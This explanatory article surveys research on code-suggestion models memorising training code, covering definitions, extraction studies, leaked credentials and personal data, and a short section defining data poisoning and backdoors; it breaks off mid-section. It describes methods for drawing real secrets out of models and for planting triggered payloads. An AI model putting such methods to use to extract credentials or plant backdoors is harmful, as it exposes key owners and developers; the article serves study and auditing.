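# Why code-suggestion models memorise and reproduce training snippets, and what that means for poisoning

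## What is a code-suggestion model, and when has it memorised a snippet?

A code-suggestion model is a language model that proposes program code. It may continue the line a developer is typing, fill a gap in a file, answer a request in a chat window, or complete a whole task as an agent that edits files and runs commands. Companies train these models on very large collections of existing code, most of it public. A model occasionally reproduces some of that code, either word for word or as the same logic written differently, and researchers call this memorisation. Through the same learning process, a model can also pick up a pattern that someone has deliberately planted in public code and later suggest it to other developers. Planting such a pattern is called data poisoning.

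### How a model produces a suggestion

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. A program called a tokenizer cuts the code into tokens from a fixed list. The list for Mellum 2, a model that the software company JetBrains built for its programming editors, has 98,304 tokens (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*).

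Given the tokens so far (the context), the model computes a score for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, set out the conversion, which for a token *i* with score $z_i$ is

$$P(x_{n+1}=i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The first gets a probability of about 71% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 55% at 2, so a low temperature favours the likeliest token and a high one spreads the choice.

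A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the suggestion is complete. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on privacy auditing, describes the common rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Most tests of memorisation use greedy decoding, but many deployed systems sample.

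Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next in each document more probable. This objective makes no distinction between learning a rule of Python and learning one particular file.

Developers mostly work in the middle of a file, but a model that only continues text from the cursor cannot use the code below it. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging the training documents. They split each document they rearranged at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moved the middle to the end, with marker tokens between the parts. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it reaches the middle, it has both sides in its context. In the editor, the software sends the code above and below the cursor in the same order, and the model writes the missing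 part. Kojic and colleagues applied the method to half of all documents in the first phase of Mellum 2's training, and to half of the source-code files in the last phase.

Chat assistants and agents also generate text token by token, but from a different context. In a chat, the context holds the request and perhaps some files. An agent's context grows with each file it opens and the output of each command it runs. Developers prepare models for these uses with post-training (any training after the main run), which includes fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, also trained their model to fill gaps by writing search-and-replace edits, a format close to the changes that programmers submit to shared projects.

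The code comes from several kinds of public source. The Stack v2, one of the largest open datasets, holds 32.1 terabytes in more than 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). It draws on the Software Heritage archive, on proposed changes ("pull requests") and issue reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, and on Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with text. The Qwen Team used GitHub files, pull requests and code reviews, along with web pages. About 600 billion tokens of their data keep whole repositories together so that the model can learn how files depend on one another. Kojic and colleagues collected permissively licensed files, removed duplicates, and trained on the remaining raw code three times.

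Some developers clean the data further. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) drops repositories that contain server passwords or keys, blanks out the keys common in mobile and web projects, and strips licence headers.

### What counts as memorised

"Memorisation" describes what a model does when tested. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the word to mean that the right prompt can make a model generate near-copies of certain training examples. They do not claim that a model "contains" its training data in a form from which anyone could retrieve an arbitrary item.

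Verbatim reproduction is output that exactly matches a stretch of training code. Every study needs a minimum length, since a line like `a = 1` appears in many unrelated programs. Yang and colleagues require six lines. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, require 50 tokens. To set that threshold, they compared news articles with training data older than the articles. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. But code repeats itself more than news prose does, and 50 tokens of import statements could plausibly match just because programmers follow the same conventions.

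Near-verbatim reproduction allows small edits up to a stated threshold. One measure is normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Pappu and colleagues count distances up to 0.1 as near-verbatim. Another measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of tokens two texts share. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses both kinds of measure because a filter that blocks exact copies still lets slightly altered ones through.

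A separate matter is which prompt brings the snippet out. Write a training example as a prefix *p* followed by a continuation *x*. The continuation is *discoverably* memorised if the model, given *p*, produces *x*:

$$[p \,\|\, x] \in \text{training data} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Gen}(p)=x$$

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, illustrate discoverable memorisation with a phone number. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is discoverable. They called this property "extractable", but Nasr and colleagues later gave that word another meaning. In the later sense, a snippet is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. An auditor who has the data can measure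 discoverable memorisation directly, whereas extractable memorisation describes what an outsider could obtain. In code, the gap between them may be narrower than it sounds, because a developer working on a copy of a public project unintentionally prompts the model with prefixes from its training data.

Both definitions treat the output as fixed, but sampling can produce different outputs from the same prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts how many tries it takes to obtain the snippet at least once with a given probability. If one try succeeds with probability *q*, then *n* independent tries succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. At *q* = 1%, 69 tries give a better than even chance of obtaining the snippet, yet a single greedy test could classify it as not memorised.

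None of this shows *why* the output matches. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that ends in `range(10`, where any competent model will close the bracket. Counterfactual memorisation deals with the problem by comparing two models. Take a training example *x* with prompt $x_p$ and target $x_t$, a model $f_1$ whose training data includes *x*, and a control model $f_2$ whose training data is the same except that *x* is missing. Then *x* is counterfactually memorised if

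$$f_1(x_p)=x_t \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(x_p)\neq x_t$$

under greedy decoding. In the near-verbatim version, the output of $f_1$ lies within the edit-distance threshold and that of $f_2$ does not.

Pappu and colleagues adapted this yes-or-no condition from a graded score in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The score is the average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. In a collection of news articles, an old report in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice built from a template scored 0.04, because removing one of many near-copies hardly changes a model's predictions.

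The method takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the data. *TRAP* (2026) proves that a single pair of models, each trained the same way on a random half of the data, gives the right answer on average, though the estimate from any one pair is noisy. Pappu and colleagues instead used one fixed control model that had none of the test examples in its training data.

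### Same code, different text

Programs can do the same thing while looking nothing alike, so a definition that compares text will miss some copying. Software engineers had a vocabulary for this long before language models. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, sort "clones", meaning pieces of duplicated or similar code, into four types:

- Type I: identical code, apart from spacing, layout and comments.
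- Type II: the same structure, with different names, literal values or data types as well.
- Type III: a copy with some statements added, removed or changed.
- Type IV: code that performs the same computation through different syntax.

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) still uses the same four types. Some studies define them more strictly, such as Yang and colleagues, who describe Type I as an exact match that includes comments and whitespace. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Type IV with a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* and the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Roy and Cordy point out that two programmers can produce such a pair without copying. A model can also arrive at the same logic independently, so matching behaviour is weak evidence of memorisation unless a control model fails to match it.

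Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, include that comparison in their definition. They count a function as functionally memorised if the model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of a set of inputs, the two texts overlap little (a BLEU score below 0.75), and a reference model not trained on that function does not produce equivalent behaviour from the same prompt.

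### One function, four outputs

Take an invented function that prices a parcel, and suppose that it sits in one public repository.

```python
def parcel_fee(weight, zone, member):
    rates = {"A": 3.10, "B": 4.75, "C": 7.20}
    fee = rates[zone]
    if weight > 2:
        fee += (weight - 2) * 0.85
    if member:
        fee *= 0.93
    if fee < 3.50:
        fee = 3.50
    return round(fee, 2)
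```

The prompt is the function's first line, and the target is the other nine lines. A control model that was not trained on this function writes a different pricing rule.

If the model under test returns the nine lines exactly, this is both verbatim reproduction and discoverable memorisation. It is also counterfactual memorisation, because the control model fails to return them. The function is extractable too, because a stranger could easily type that first line.

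If the model returns the same lines with `fee` renamed to `cost` and `rates` to `table`, the output is a Type II clone, which any programmer would call a copy. But the renaming takes 32 single-character edits in a text of 225 characters, a distance of 0.14. This is above the 0.1 threshold, so the output doesn't count as memorised. If the model had renamed only `rates`, the distance would be 0.04 and the output would count, so the length of a variable name can determine the result.

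A third output does the same work another way:

```python
    extra = max(weight - 2, 0) * 0.85
    base = 3.10 if zone == "A" else 4.75 if zone == "B" else 7.20
    discount = 0.93 if member else 1
    return round(max(3.50, (base + extra) * discount), 2)
```

Every textual test misses this version. It would be a Type IV clone, except that the original stops with an error for an unknown zone, while this version charges the zone C rate. If one test input in ten has an unknown zone, the two agree on 90% of inputs, which is enough for functional memorisation. The seven arbitrary numbers suggest that this version came from the training data, because a model could hardly work them out from the function's name.

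Finally, the model might leave the function empty and go on to write this:

```python
def main():
    parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
    parser.add_argument("--verbose", action="store_true")
    args = parser.parse_args()
if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()
```

If thousands of public files contain these six lines, the lines meet the six-line minimum for verbatim reproduction, even though they reproduce nothing from the parcel function.

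| Output | Clone of the original | Verbatim | Near-verbatim (distance up to 0.1) | Counterfactual | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Type I | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the text matches |
| Renamed variables | Type II | No | No | Only with a looser text threshold | Yes, if BLEU is below 0.75 |
| Rewritten | Type IV, nearly | No | No | In behaviour only | Yes |
| Boilerplate | None | Yes, of other files | Yes, of other files | No | No |

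The boilerplate fails the counterfactual test because the control model would write it too. The lines may be so conventional that a model can predict them from general knowledge of Python, or the model may have learned this exact text from thousands of copies, so that removing any one file changes nothing. A licence notice that a model reproduces perfectly is an example of the second case, and it would be odd to say that the model had not learned it from the training data. A low counterfactual score means that no single document was responsible for the output.

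### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in training data to change what the trained model does. Each document with such content is a poison document, and the planted pattern is the association it is meant to teach between a context and an output. The trigger is the context that calls up the output, and the payload is the output the poisoner wants, such as an insecure line of code. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Researchers report its strength as an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Harmful content also gets into training data without anyone having aimed it at a model, which is called incidental contamination. Yang and colleagues warn that public datasets may contain vulnerable or even malicious code, which a model can learn and pass on to its users. The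 counterfactual comparison also applies to poisoning, but because a poisoner may spread a pattern over many documents, the control model's training data must contain none of them.

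## How much training code can be drawn out of these models?

Published rates of verbatim reproduction range from less than 0.01% to more than 50%. Most of this gap comes from differences in what people asked the model to do and in the total that researchers used to calculate the percentage. Different definitions of copying cannot explain it, because the studies at the two ends both set the minimum at about six lines of identical code.

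### In everyday use

The lowest figure comes from the earliest study, *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021). Nearly 300 GitHub employees used the company's assistant Copilot in their daily work while it was still in development. The study examined the 453,780 Python suggestions they had received by 7 May 2021. These were spread over 396 "user weeks", each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

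GitHub could search the training data directly. An automatic filter split the code into "words", counting each bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignoring spaces and line breaks. It kept a suggestion if at least 60 words in a row, or about six average lines, matched the training code. Code that the developer had already typed counted towards the 60, so the filter could keep a short suggestion that completed a well-known snippet.

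Only 473 suggestions, or 0.1%, passed. The engineer who ran the study then sorted them by hand. Many were near-repeats, as when a developer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same code again. Removing these left 185. Of those, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that nearly everyone would write the same way. The engineer called the remaining 41 recitations. That is about one in every 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten user weeks.

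The hand sorting makes a large difference. Counting all 185 gives a match roughly every two user weeks, and GitHub published the matched code so that others could sort it differently. The choice of denominator also lowers the rate, because a suggestion of one or two lines can reach 60 words only together with the code around it.

The recitations tended to occur in nearly empty files. At the top of a new file, the model has little context, so its most likely continuation is often text that many other files contain. Copilot once began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared about 700,000 times in its training data. Another time it reproduced coursework from a robotics class almost word for word. Each of the 41 recitations matched at least ten public files, and 35 matched more than a hundred. Further down a file, the developer's own code makes the context unusual,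 and copies become rare. GitHub later made Copilot wait for a minimum amount of content before suggesting anything, which would have prevented some of the 41.

The developers were professionals working mostly inside large files, so a student who starts a new script every day would probably see more recitations. The filter also misses altered copies, and GitHub has long since replaced the model.

In the more recent *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied chat models in ordinary use. They gave 3,696 everyday requests, such as a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial, to models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the generated characters were part of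 such a match. For people writing on the same kinds of task, the median was zero.

Fifty characters is about one line of code or a short sentence, and many of the matches were stock phrases that anyone might write. But memorisation also played a part. When the researchers asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the models' training cut-off as for later ones.

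For six of the nine models, the longest match contained code, even though none of the requests was a coding task. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up the web server Nginx. Aerni and colleagues conclude that code is more prone to reproduction than prose. That seems likely, although they did not measure a separate rate for code.

### When researchers go looking for copies

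Yang and colleagues gave two open models no context except the marker that begins a document, and had each generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens. The models were CodeParrot, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and CodeParrot-small, which has 110 million. Both were trained on the same set of about 50 gigabytes of Python. The researchers then used a program that finds duplicated code to compare the outputs with the training files. About 57% of the larger model's outputs and 43% of the smaller one's contained at least six lines copied exactly from the training code.

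The larger model's outputs contained 40,125 different copied snippets, up to 53 lines long. In a random sample of 381, the researchers found documentation in 277 and program code in 239, with many containing both. A licence or copyright notice appeared in 216 and import statements in 129, but only 39 included a method definition. Much of what the model copied was therefore the standard opening of a Python file, which is unsurprising when the model has to start a file from nothing.

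What the model copied depended on the prompt. The researchers also prompted it with function definitions from files outside its training data, which is closer to what a developer does. In a new sample of 381 copied snippets, the number with method calls rose from 25 to 60, and the number with exception handling rose from 9 to 32. Licence notices stayed just as common, because the model finished the function and then wrote a licence. When the prompt was a frequently copied text, usually a licence, the model moved on to the body of the file, and 330 of the 381 snippets contained code.

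The number of different snippets also depends on the size of the model and on how much it writes:

| Model | Outputs | Up to 256 tokens each | Up to 512 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 20,000 | 16,966 | 23,574 | 35,363 |
| CodeParrot | 5,000 | 9,785 | 14,645 | 22,570 |
| CodeParrot | 20,000 | 26,420 | 40,125 | 61,787 |

At 512 tokens, the larger model produced 70% more copied snippets than the smaller one. Letting it write four times as much per output yielded 2.3 times as many. New snippets became rarer as sampling continued but did not run out. Ten million outputs yielded more than eight million different snippets. The number of snippets extracted therefore depends on how many outputs the researchers sample.

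Yang and colleagues also tested StarCoder and InCoder, two larger models already in use at the time. They ranked 20,000 outputs from each model by a score designed to pick out memorised code, then checked the top 100. Of those, 75% from StarCoder and 81% from InCoder contained code that they could find on GitHub. Because only the top-ranked outputs were checked, these percentages don't apply to the models' outputs as a whole.

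A more direct test, which measures discoverable memorisation, is to give the model the beginning of a training snippet. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, built such a test in two stages. They took Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and cut out random spans of 150 tokens. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, an open model from Salesforce, and kept the span only if the model produced the last 50 exactly. They picked 1,000 of the spans that passed. In the second stage, they gave a range of models only the middle 50 tokens and asked for the last 50.

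The largest model, CodeGen-Mono-16B, completed 47% of the spans exactly. This does not mean that anyone can extract 47% of the training data, because the smaller CodeGen-2B-Mono had already reproduced all 1,000 spans from a longer prompt in the first stage. With half the prompt, CodeGen-2B-Mono completed only 30%. The smallest model in the family, with 350 million parameters, completed 10%.

The models reproduced blocks of data, such as dictionaries, more often than ordinary code. CodeGen-Mono-16B reproduced 93 of the 135 data blocks in the test set (69%) and 296 of the 679 pieces of ordinary code (44%). The smallest model reproduced 38% of the data blocks and 6% of the ordinary code.

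Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a similar test on English text, where the model Pythia-6.9B had the best result, 73%. They conclude that code models memorise less than natural-language models, but the comparison is loose. The English samples were selected using a different model, and each English prefix had only one continuation in the training data. A code prefix may have several, and a model scored nothing if it recalled a continuation other than the one in the test set.

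The English test also had an approximate control in GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. It completed at most 1.8% of the samples, so guessing explains very little of the 73%. The code test had no such control, because any of the models might have been trained on the files. GPT-Neo, trained mostly on English with some code from GitHub, completed 5.8% of the code samples, but it is unclear how many of those it had memorised and how many it could predict without memorising.

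### Secrets and personal data

Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys and personal details in public code. A model can reproduce these too, even when nobody asks for them. In the 20,000 unprompted outputs from CodeParrot, Yang and colleagues found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that matched the training data exactly.

Researchers who deliberately try to extract keys from a model must also work out which ones are real, because a model can easily generate a fake string that looks like a key. For commercial models, they have had to do this without the training data.

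In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered Copilot. They wrote 512 prompts for it to complete with details such as an address, a diagnosis or a password, and collected five short outputs for each. A statistical filter kept the 1,443 outputs that looked most like memorised text. They then searched for these on GitHub and kept the 124 with between 1 and 100 hits. They reasoned that a string with more hits is unlikely to be private and a string with none cannot be confirmed. Checking the 124 by hand, they counted 43 leaks. The paper reports this as about 8% of the prompts, which is 1.7% of the 2,560 outputs.

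Only 13 of the 43 leaks were about the person or item in the prompt. In the other 30, the model gave real information about somebody else, often a person whose details appeared nearby in the same file. Most of the leaks were identifying details, including 15 dates of birth and 9 email addresses. Four were secrets such as passwords and private keys. Niu and colleagues attribute this low number to GitHub scanning public code for secrets and warning their owners. The true number of leaks may be higher, because people could have deleted some of the files after the model was trained.

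Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied only passwords and keys in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*. They removed credentials from real public files and asked two commercial assistants to fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 strings in the form of a credential, and at least 3.6% of them (about 97) were real strings from GitHub. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129, of which at least 5.4% (about 7) were real. Two of the credentials still worked.

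Security Boulevard's *Yes, GitHub’s Copilot can Leak (Real) Secrets* (2023) reports that some of the real secrets Copilot suggested were ones the researchers had removed, and others came from different repositories. Removing a secret from a file before opening the file in an assistant therefore doesn't stop the assistant from suggesting a copy the model has already learned, and it may also suggest someone else's secret.

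*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher success rate, using five open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers chose 1,200 public files that contained one of six common types of key or identifier, cut each file off just after the opening characters that all keys of that type share, and had each model write the rest. They counted a result as real if the online service accepted it or if a search found it on GitHub outside a usage example.

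The five models produced 1,076 real secrets in 6,000 attempts, or 18%. The rate ran from 8% for StableCode-3B to 30% for CodeLlama-13B. To improve the odds, the researchers ruled out characters that cannot occur in a key and favoured tokens with the probability pattern typical of genuine secrets. An ordinary search for the most probable continuation, using the same prompts, produced 845 secrets, and the method of Huang and colleagues produced only 230.

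The 18% overstates the practical danger. The largest group of real secrets was Stripe test keys, which developers use for trial transactions with the payment service. Nie and colleagues also chose files they knew contained a secret and gave the model the lines leading up to it. An outsider who has such a file already has the secret, unless its owner has since removed it.

### With a control model

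In 2026, Meeus and colleagues compared four open models (StarCoder, CrystalCoder and two sizes of OLMo-3) with earlier versions of the same models, saved before the training phase that contained the functions under test. None of the code studies discussed so far had compared a model with an otherwise similar one that had not seen the snippets.

The researchers looked for functions whose owners might mind seeing them copied. They used a language model to screen functions of 10 to 50 lines, keeping those with meaningful logic of their own, such as a company's pricing rules, and rejecting textbook algorithms and coursework. Between 7% and 10% qualified. The researchers tested up to 5,000 of these from each dataset, giving the model being tested the function's first line and up to 250 tokens of preceding code. They counted an output as near-verbatim if its BLEU score against the original was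 at least 0.75.

The larger OLMo-3 model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions near-verbatim, but the control model, which had not yet trained on that dataset, reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were counterfactually memorised. Across all the models and the five programming languages, the counterfactual rate was between 0.3% and 1.0%. It was up to 50% lower in the smaller OLMo-3 model than in the larger one.

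In a set of 5,000, a rate of 0.5% is 25 functions, but the true number could be higher or lower. Some of the test data also appeared in the earlier phase of OLMo-3's training, so the control may have already memorised certain functions, which would leave them out of the count. The measure also leaves out functional memorisation. However, the later model had trained on more code of every kind and may have become better at guessing, which would inflate the count.

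Without the control, the reported rate for those Python functions would have been three times as high. The raw rate would have been even more misleading for Rust, where the control reproduced up to 4.3% of the functions. The older studies may overstate their rates in the same way, especially where they count boilerplate.

### Why the figures differ so much

GitHub's automatic filter caught 0.1% of suggestions, while Yang and colleagues found copied code in 57% of outputs, using about the same minimum length for a match. One reason for the gap is that each of Yang's outputs could run to 512 tokens, which leaves far more room for a copied passage than a typical suggestion in an editor. The other is that every output began as if at the top of a file, where GitHub's recitations also clustered. Although they come from different models, the two results fit a pattern in which copying is common when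 the context is generic and rare when it is specific.

The length threshold matters most in the study of chat models by Aerni and colleagues. Nearly all the texts they collected contained a 30-character match with the web, but only about 2.5% contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% one of 1,000. Their headline figure of 7–15% uses a threshold of 50 characters. Many extraction studies require 50 tokens, which is 150 to 200 characters of ordinary text, and the figure would have been much lower at that threshold.

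The rates also depend on why researchers chose their samples. Al-Kaswan and colleagues wanted a test that could tell models apart, so they selected widely duplicated snippets that a model had already reproduced, which pushed their rate up. Meeus and colleagues pushed theirs down by leaving out the common code that models copy most, because they wanted functions that would matter to their owners. Neither rate applies to a randomly chosen line of public code.

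Researchers who can't check the training data may miss memorised code or count code that wasn't memorised. GitHub, Yang and colleagues (for CodeParrot) and Meeus and colleagues could check the data itself. The others searched GitHub or the web, which misses deleted and private files and can turn up matches that the model never trained on. Even so, a single match on a long random key is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model would almost never produce a real key by chance, whereas a match on six lines of import statements is very weak evidence.

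The Copilot trial most closely matches the real conditions of a developer working deep inside their own project, but it is the oldest study and covers only one product. The rates from Meeus and colleagues are the most recent and most carefully measured, but they apply mainly to work on copies of public projects, because the test gave the model the actual opening of each function.

| Study | Models | What the model received | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
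|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Copilot, 2021 | Employees' everyday work | All 453,780 Python suggestions; a match of 60 "words", judged by hand to be a recitation | 0.009% |
| Aerni and colleagues | Chat models from 2024 | Ordinary writing requests | Characters generated; inside a match of 50 or more characters with web text | 7–15% |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeParrot; CodeParrot-small | Nothing but a start marker | 20,000 outputs per model; at least six copied lines | 57%; 43% |
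| Yang and colleagues | StarCoder; InCoder | Nothing but a start marker | The 100 outputs ranked likeliest to be memorised, out of 20,000 | 75%; 81% |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | CodeGen-Mono-16B | 50 tokens of a duplicated file | 1,000 snippets that a smaller model had already reproduced; next 50 tokens exact | 47% |
| Niu and colleagues | Codex | Prompts for personal data and secrets | 2,560 outputs; leak confirmed through GitHub | 1.7% |
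| Huang and colleagues | Copilot; CodeWhisperer | Public files with a credential removed | 2,702 and 129 credential-like strings produced; found on GitHub | At least 3.6%; at least 5.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | Five open models | Public files cut off at the start of a secret | 6,000 attempts; secret confirmed as real | 18% |
| Meeus and colleagues | Four open models | First line of a function and the code before it | Up to 5,000 selected functions per dataset; near-verbatim, and not reproduced by the control | 0.3–1.0% |

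## Is the model recalling code or working it out?

A model can produce code that matches its training data without having memorised it, as when it closes the bracket after `range(10`. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, measured how much this matters in ordinary text. Their example is a prompt that ends "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe". Since that name follows many different phrases, the completion is poor evidence that the model memorised one particular sentence. They therefore took the probability of a continuation *s* after its own prefix *p* and divided it by its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

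$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

A ratio close to 1 means the model would write *s* after almost any prefix, while a large ratio means *s* depends on that one prefix. Tiwari and colleagues found that in the largest LLaMA and OPT models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test counts as memorised were merely common. They did not test code, which is more repetitive than prose, so the share there could be even higher.

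Researchers have tried three ways to tell whether a model is recalling code or working it out. They compare the model with one that has not seen the code, alter the prompt slightly, or compare the output with a known solution to the task.

### Comparing with a model that has not seen the code

Training a separate control model for every snippet takes a lot of compute. Tiwari and colleagues had to train a small model 50 extra times to test 50 phrases. Meeus and colleagues instead used earlier saved versions of the models as controls, as they did for near-verbatim copies. For OLMo-3, they compared the version saved before a phase called midtraining with the version saved after it. For StarCoder, they compared StarCoderBase, the control, with the same model after about two more passes through 35 billion tokens of Python.

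Both versions received the same prompts as in the near-verbatim test. The prompts left out the description that programmers often write under a function's first line, so the models' only information about what the function should do came from its name and the surrounding code.

To find out whether two functions behave alike, someone has to run them. This is difficult with code from real projects, which depends on other files, databases and online services. The researchers gave the job to a coding agent, Claude Code, which worked through these steps for each function:

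1. It read the original function and its file, and built stand-ins for whatever the function depended on.
2. It designed ten inputs that would exercise different parts of the original, without looking at what the models had written.
3. It ran the original and both models' versions on every input, and recorded the returned values, errors, printed text, changes to data and calls to outside services.
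4. It counted an input as a match only if the two records were the same, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Requiring a match on only 80% of inputs allows for small differences, such as returning zero where the original stops with an error. The researchers kept a result only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, gave at least two different outcomes, and the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines. About 90% of the functions passed these checks. When a language model had to write the inputs and set-up code, with one chance to correct its mistakes, only 12.8% of one set of Python functions passed.

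One of the paper's examples is a function that calculates a sales commission. The entire prompt was this line:

```python
def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:
```

The training function contains commission rates for the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Each city has four rates, for sales up to 500, up to 1,000, up to 10,000, and above that. The code loops through the thresholds to find the right rate, and it stops with an error if the city isn't listed.

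After midtraining, the larger OLMo-3 model wrote a table of rates for the same three cities and used the same thresholds. But it stored the rates without the thresholds, chose between them with a chain of `if` statements, and returned zero for an unknown city. The two functions agreed on eight of the ten inputs, but their BLEU score was 0.26, below the 0.75 that counts as near-verbatim. The control wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and matched on none of the ten inputs.

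No one could work out those Bulgarian rates from the prompt, so the model must have learned them. It may not have learned them from this file alone, because the training data contained other functions with very similar logic.

Across all the models and languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions were functionally memorised: 1.0–3.4% for the larger OLMo-3 model, 0.7–2.8% for the smaller one, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the last two scored low partly because they are weaker at coding and produce fewer working functions overall. StarCoder's control had also already been trained on the same Python files, so the comparison could measure only the effect of the extra passes.

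These rates exclude functions that a text comparison would also have caught, but there were few of those. Of the functions that the behavioural test flagged for the larger OLMo-3 model, text matching missed 92.2%. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions flagged by text matching did not behave like the original. In one case, the model copied a function for looking up book ratings almost word for word, but replaced the original's secret key with a variable. The behavioural test missed this copy, giving it a match of zero, while its BLEU score was 0.88. An audit therefore needs both tests.

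The control made a large difference here too. For functions written in C, the larger OLMo-3 model matched the original's behaviour 8.1% of the time and the control 6.3%, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points, yet the paper counts 3.4% of the C functions as memorised. Both figures can be right only if at least 1.6% of the C functions were matched by the control but not by the later model, which had just trained on them. Functions evidently cross the 80% line in both directions for reasons other than memorisation, so part of the 3.4% is probably chance.

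Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the near-verbatim copies, the later model may simply be better at programming. They respond that the prompts did not describe what each function should do, and that the functions had enough logic of their own for a faithful copy to matter whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

This answer works well for the commission rates but less well for some other examples. One C function identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits, and the later model matched it on nine inputs out of ten. The digits each brand uses are public, so a model could have learned them elsewhere. Another function checks whether everyone in a ticket queue can get the right change, and it seems more like a programming exercise than a company's secret.

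Training two models the same way on complementary halves of the data, as in *TRAP*, would avoid the problem because both would get the same amount of training. But it would require a second full training run.

Even with ready-made controls, the behavioural test takes two to five minutes per function. The researchers also tried asking a language model whether two functions have the same logic. The best judge found 68% of the true matches at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of the non-matching functions. But only 89 of the 4,510 Python functions were true matches, so that judge would find about 61 of them and raise about 44 false alarms. It can narrow down the candidates, but someone still has to run the code to confirm a match.

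Comparing the model with a good control gives the best evidence of recall, but most outsiders can't do this because companies rarely release earlier versions of their commercial models.

### Changing the prompt slightly

Anyone who can use a model can try the next test, which is to change the wording of a problem by increasing amounts. A model that has memorised the solution may fail after a small change, whereas the performance of one that can work the problem out should decline gradually as the changes grow.

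In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to eight open code models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The tasks were writing code, writing tests, repairing bugs, finding security flaws and summarising code. They made five increasingly altered versions of each problem, by paraphrasing problems stated in English and giving random names to more and more of the variables in problems that contained code. They collected several answers to each version and averaged the scores.

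Let $m_0$ be the average score on the original problem and $m_1$ to $m_5$ the scores on the altered versions. The sensitivity of the model to problem *X* is the largest drop from one version to the next:

$$\text{sensitivity}(X)=\max_k\,(m_k-m_{k+1})$$

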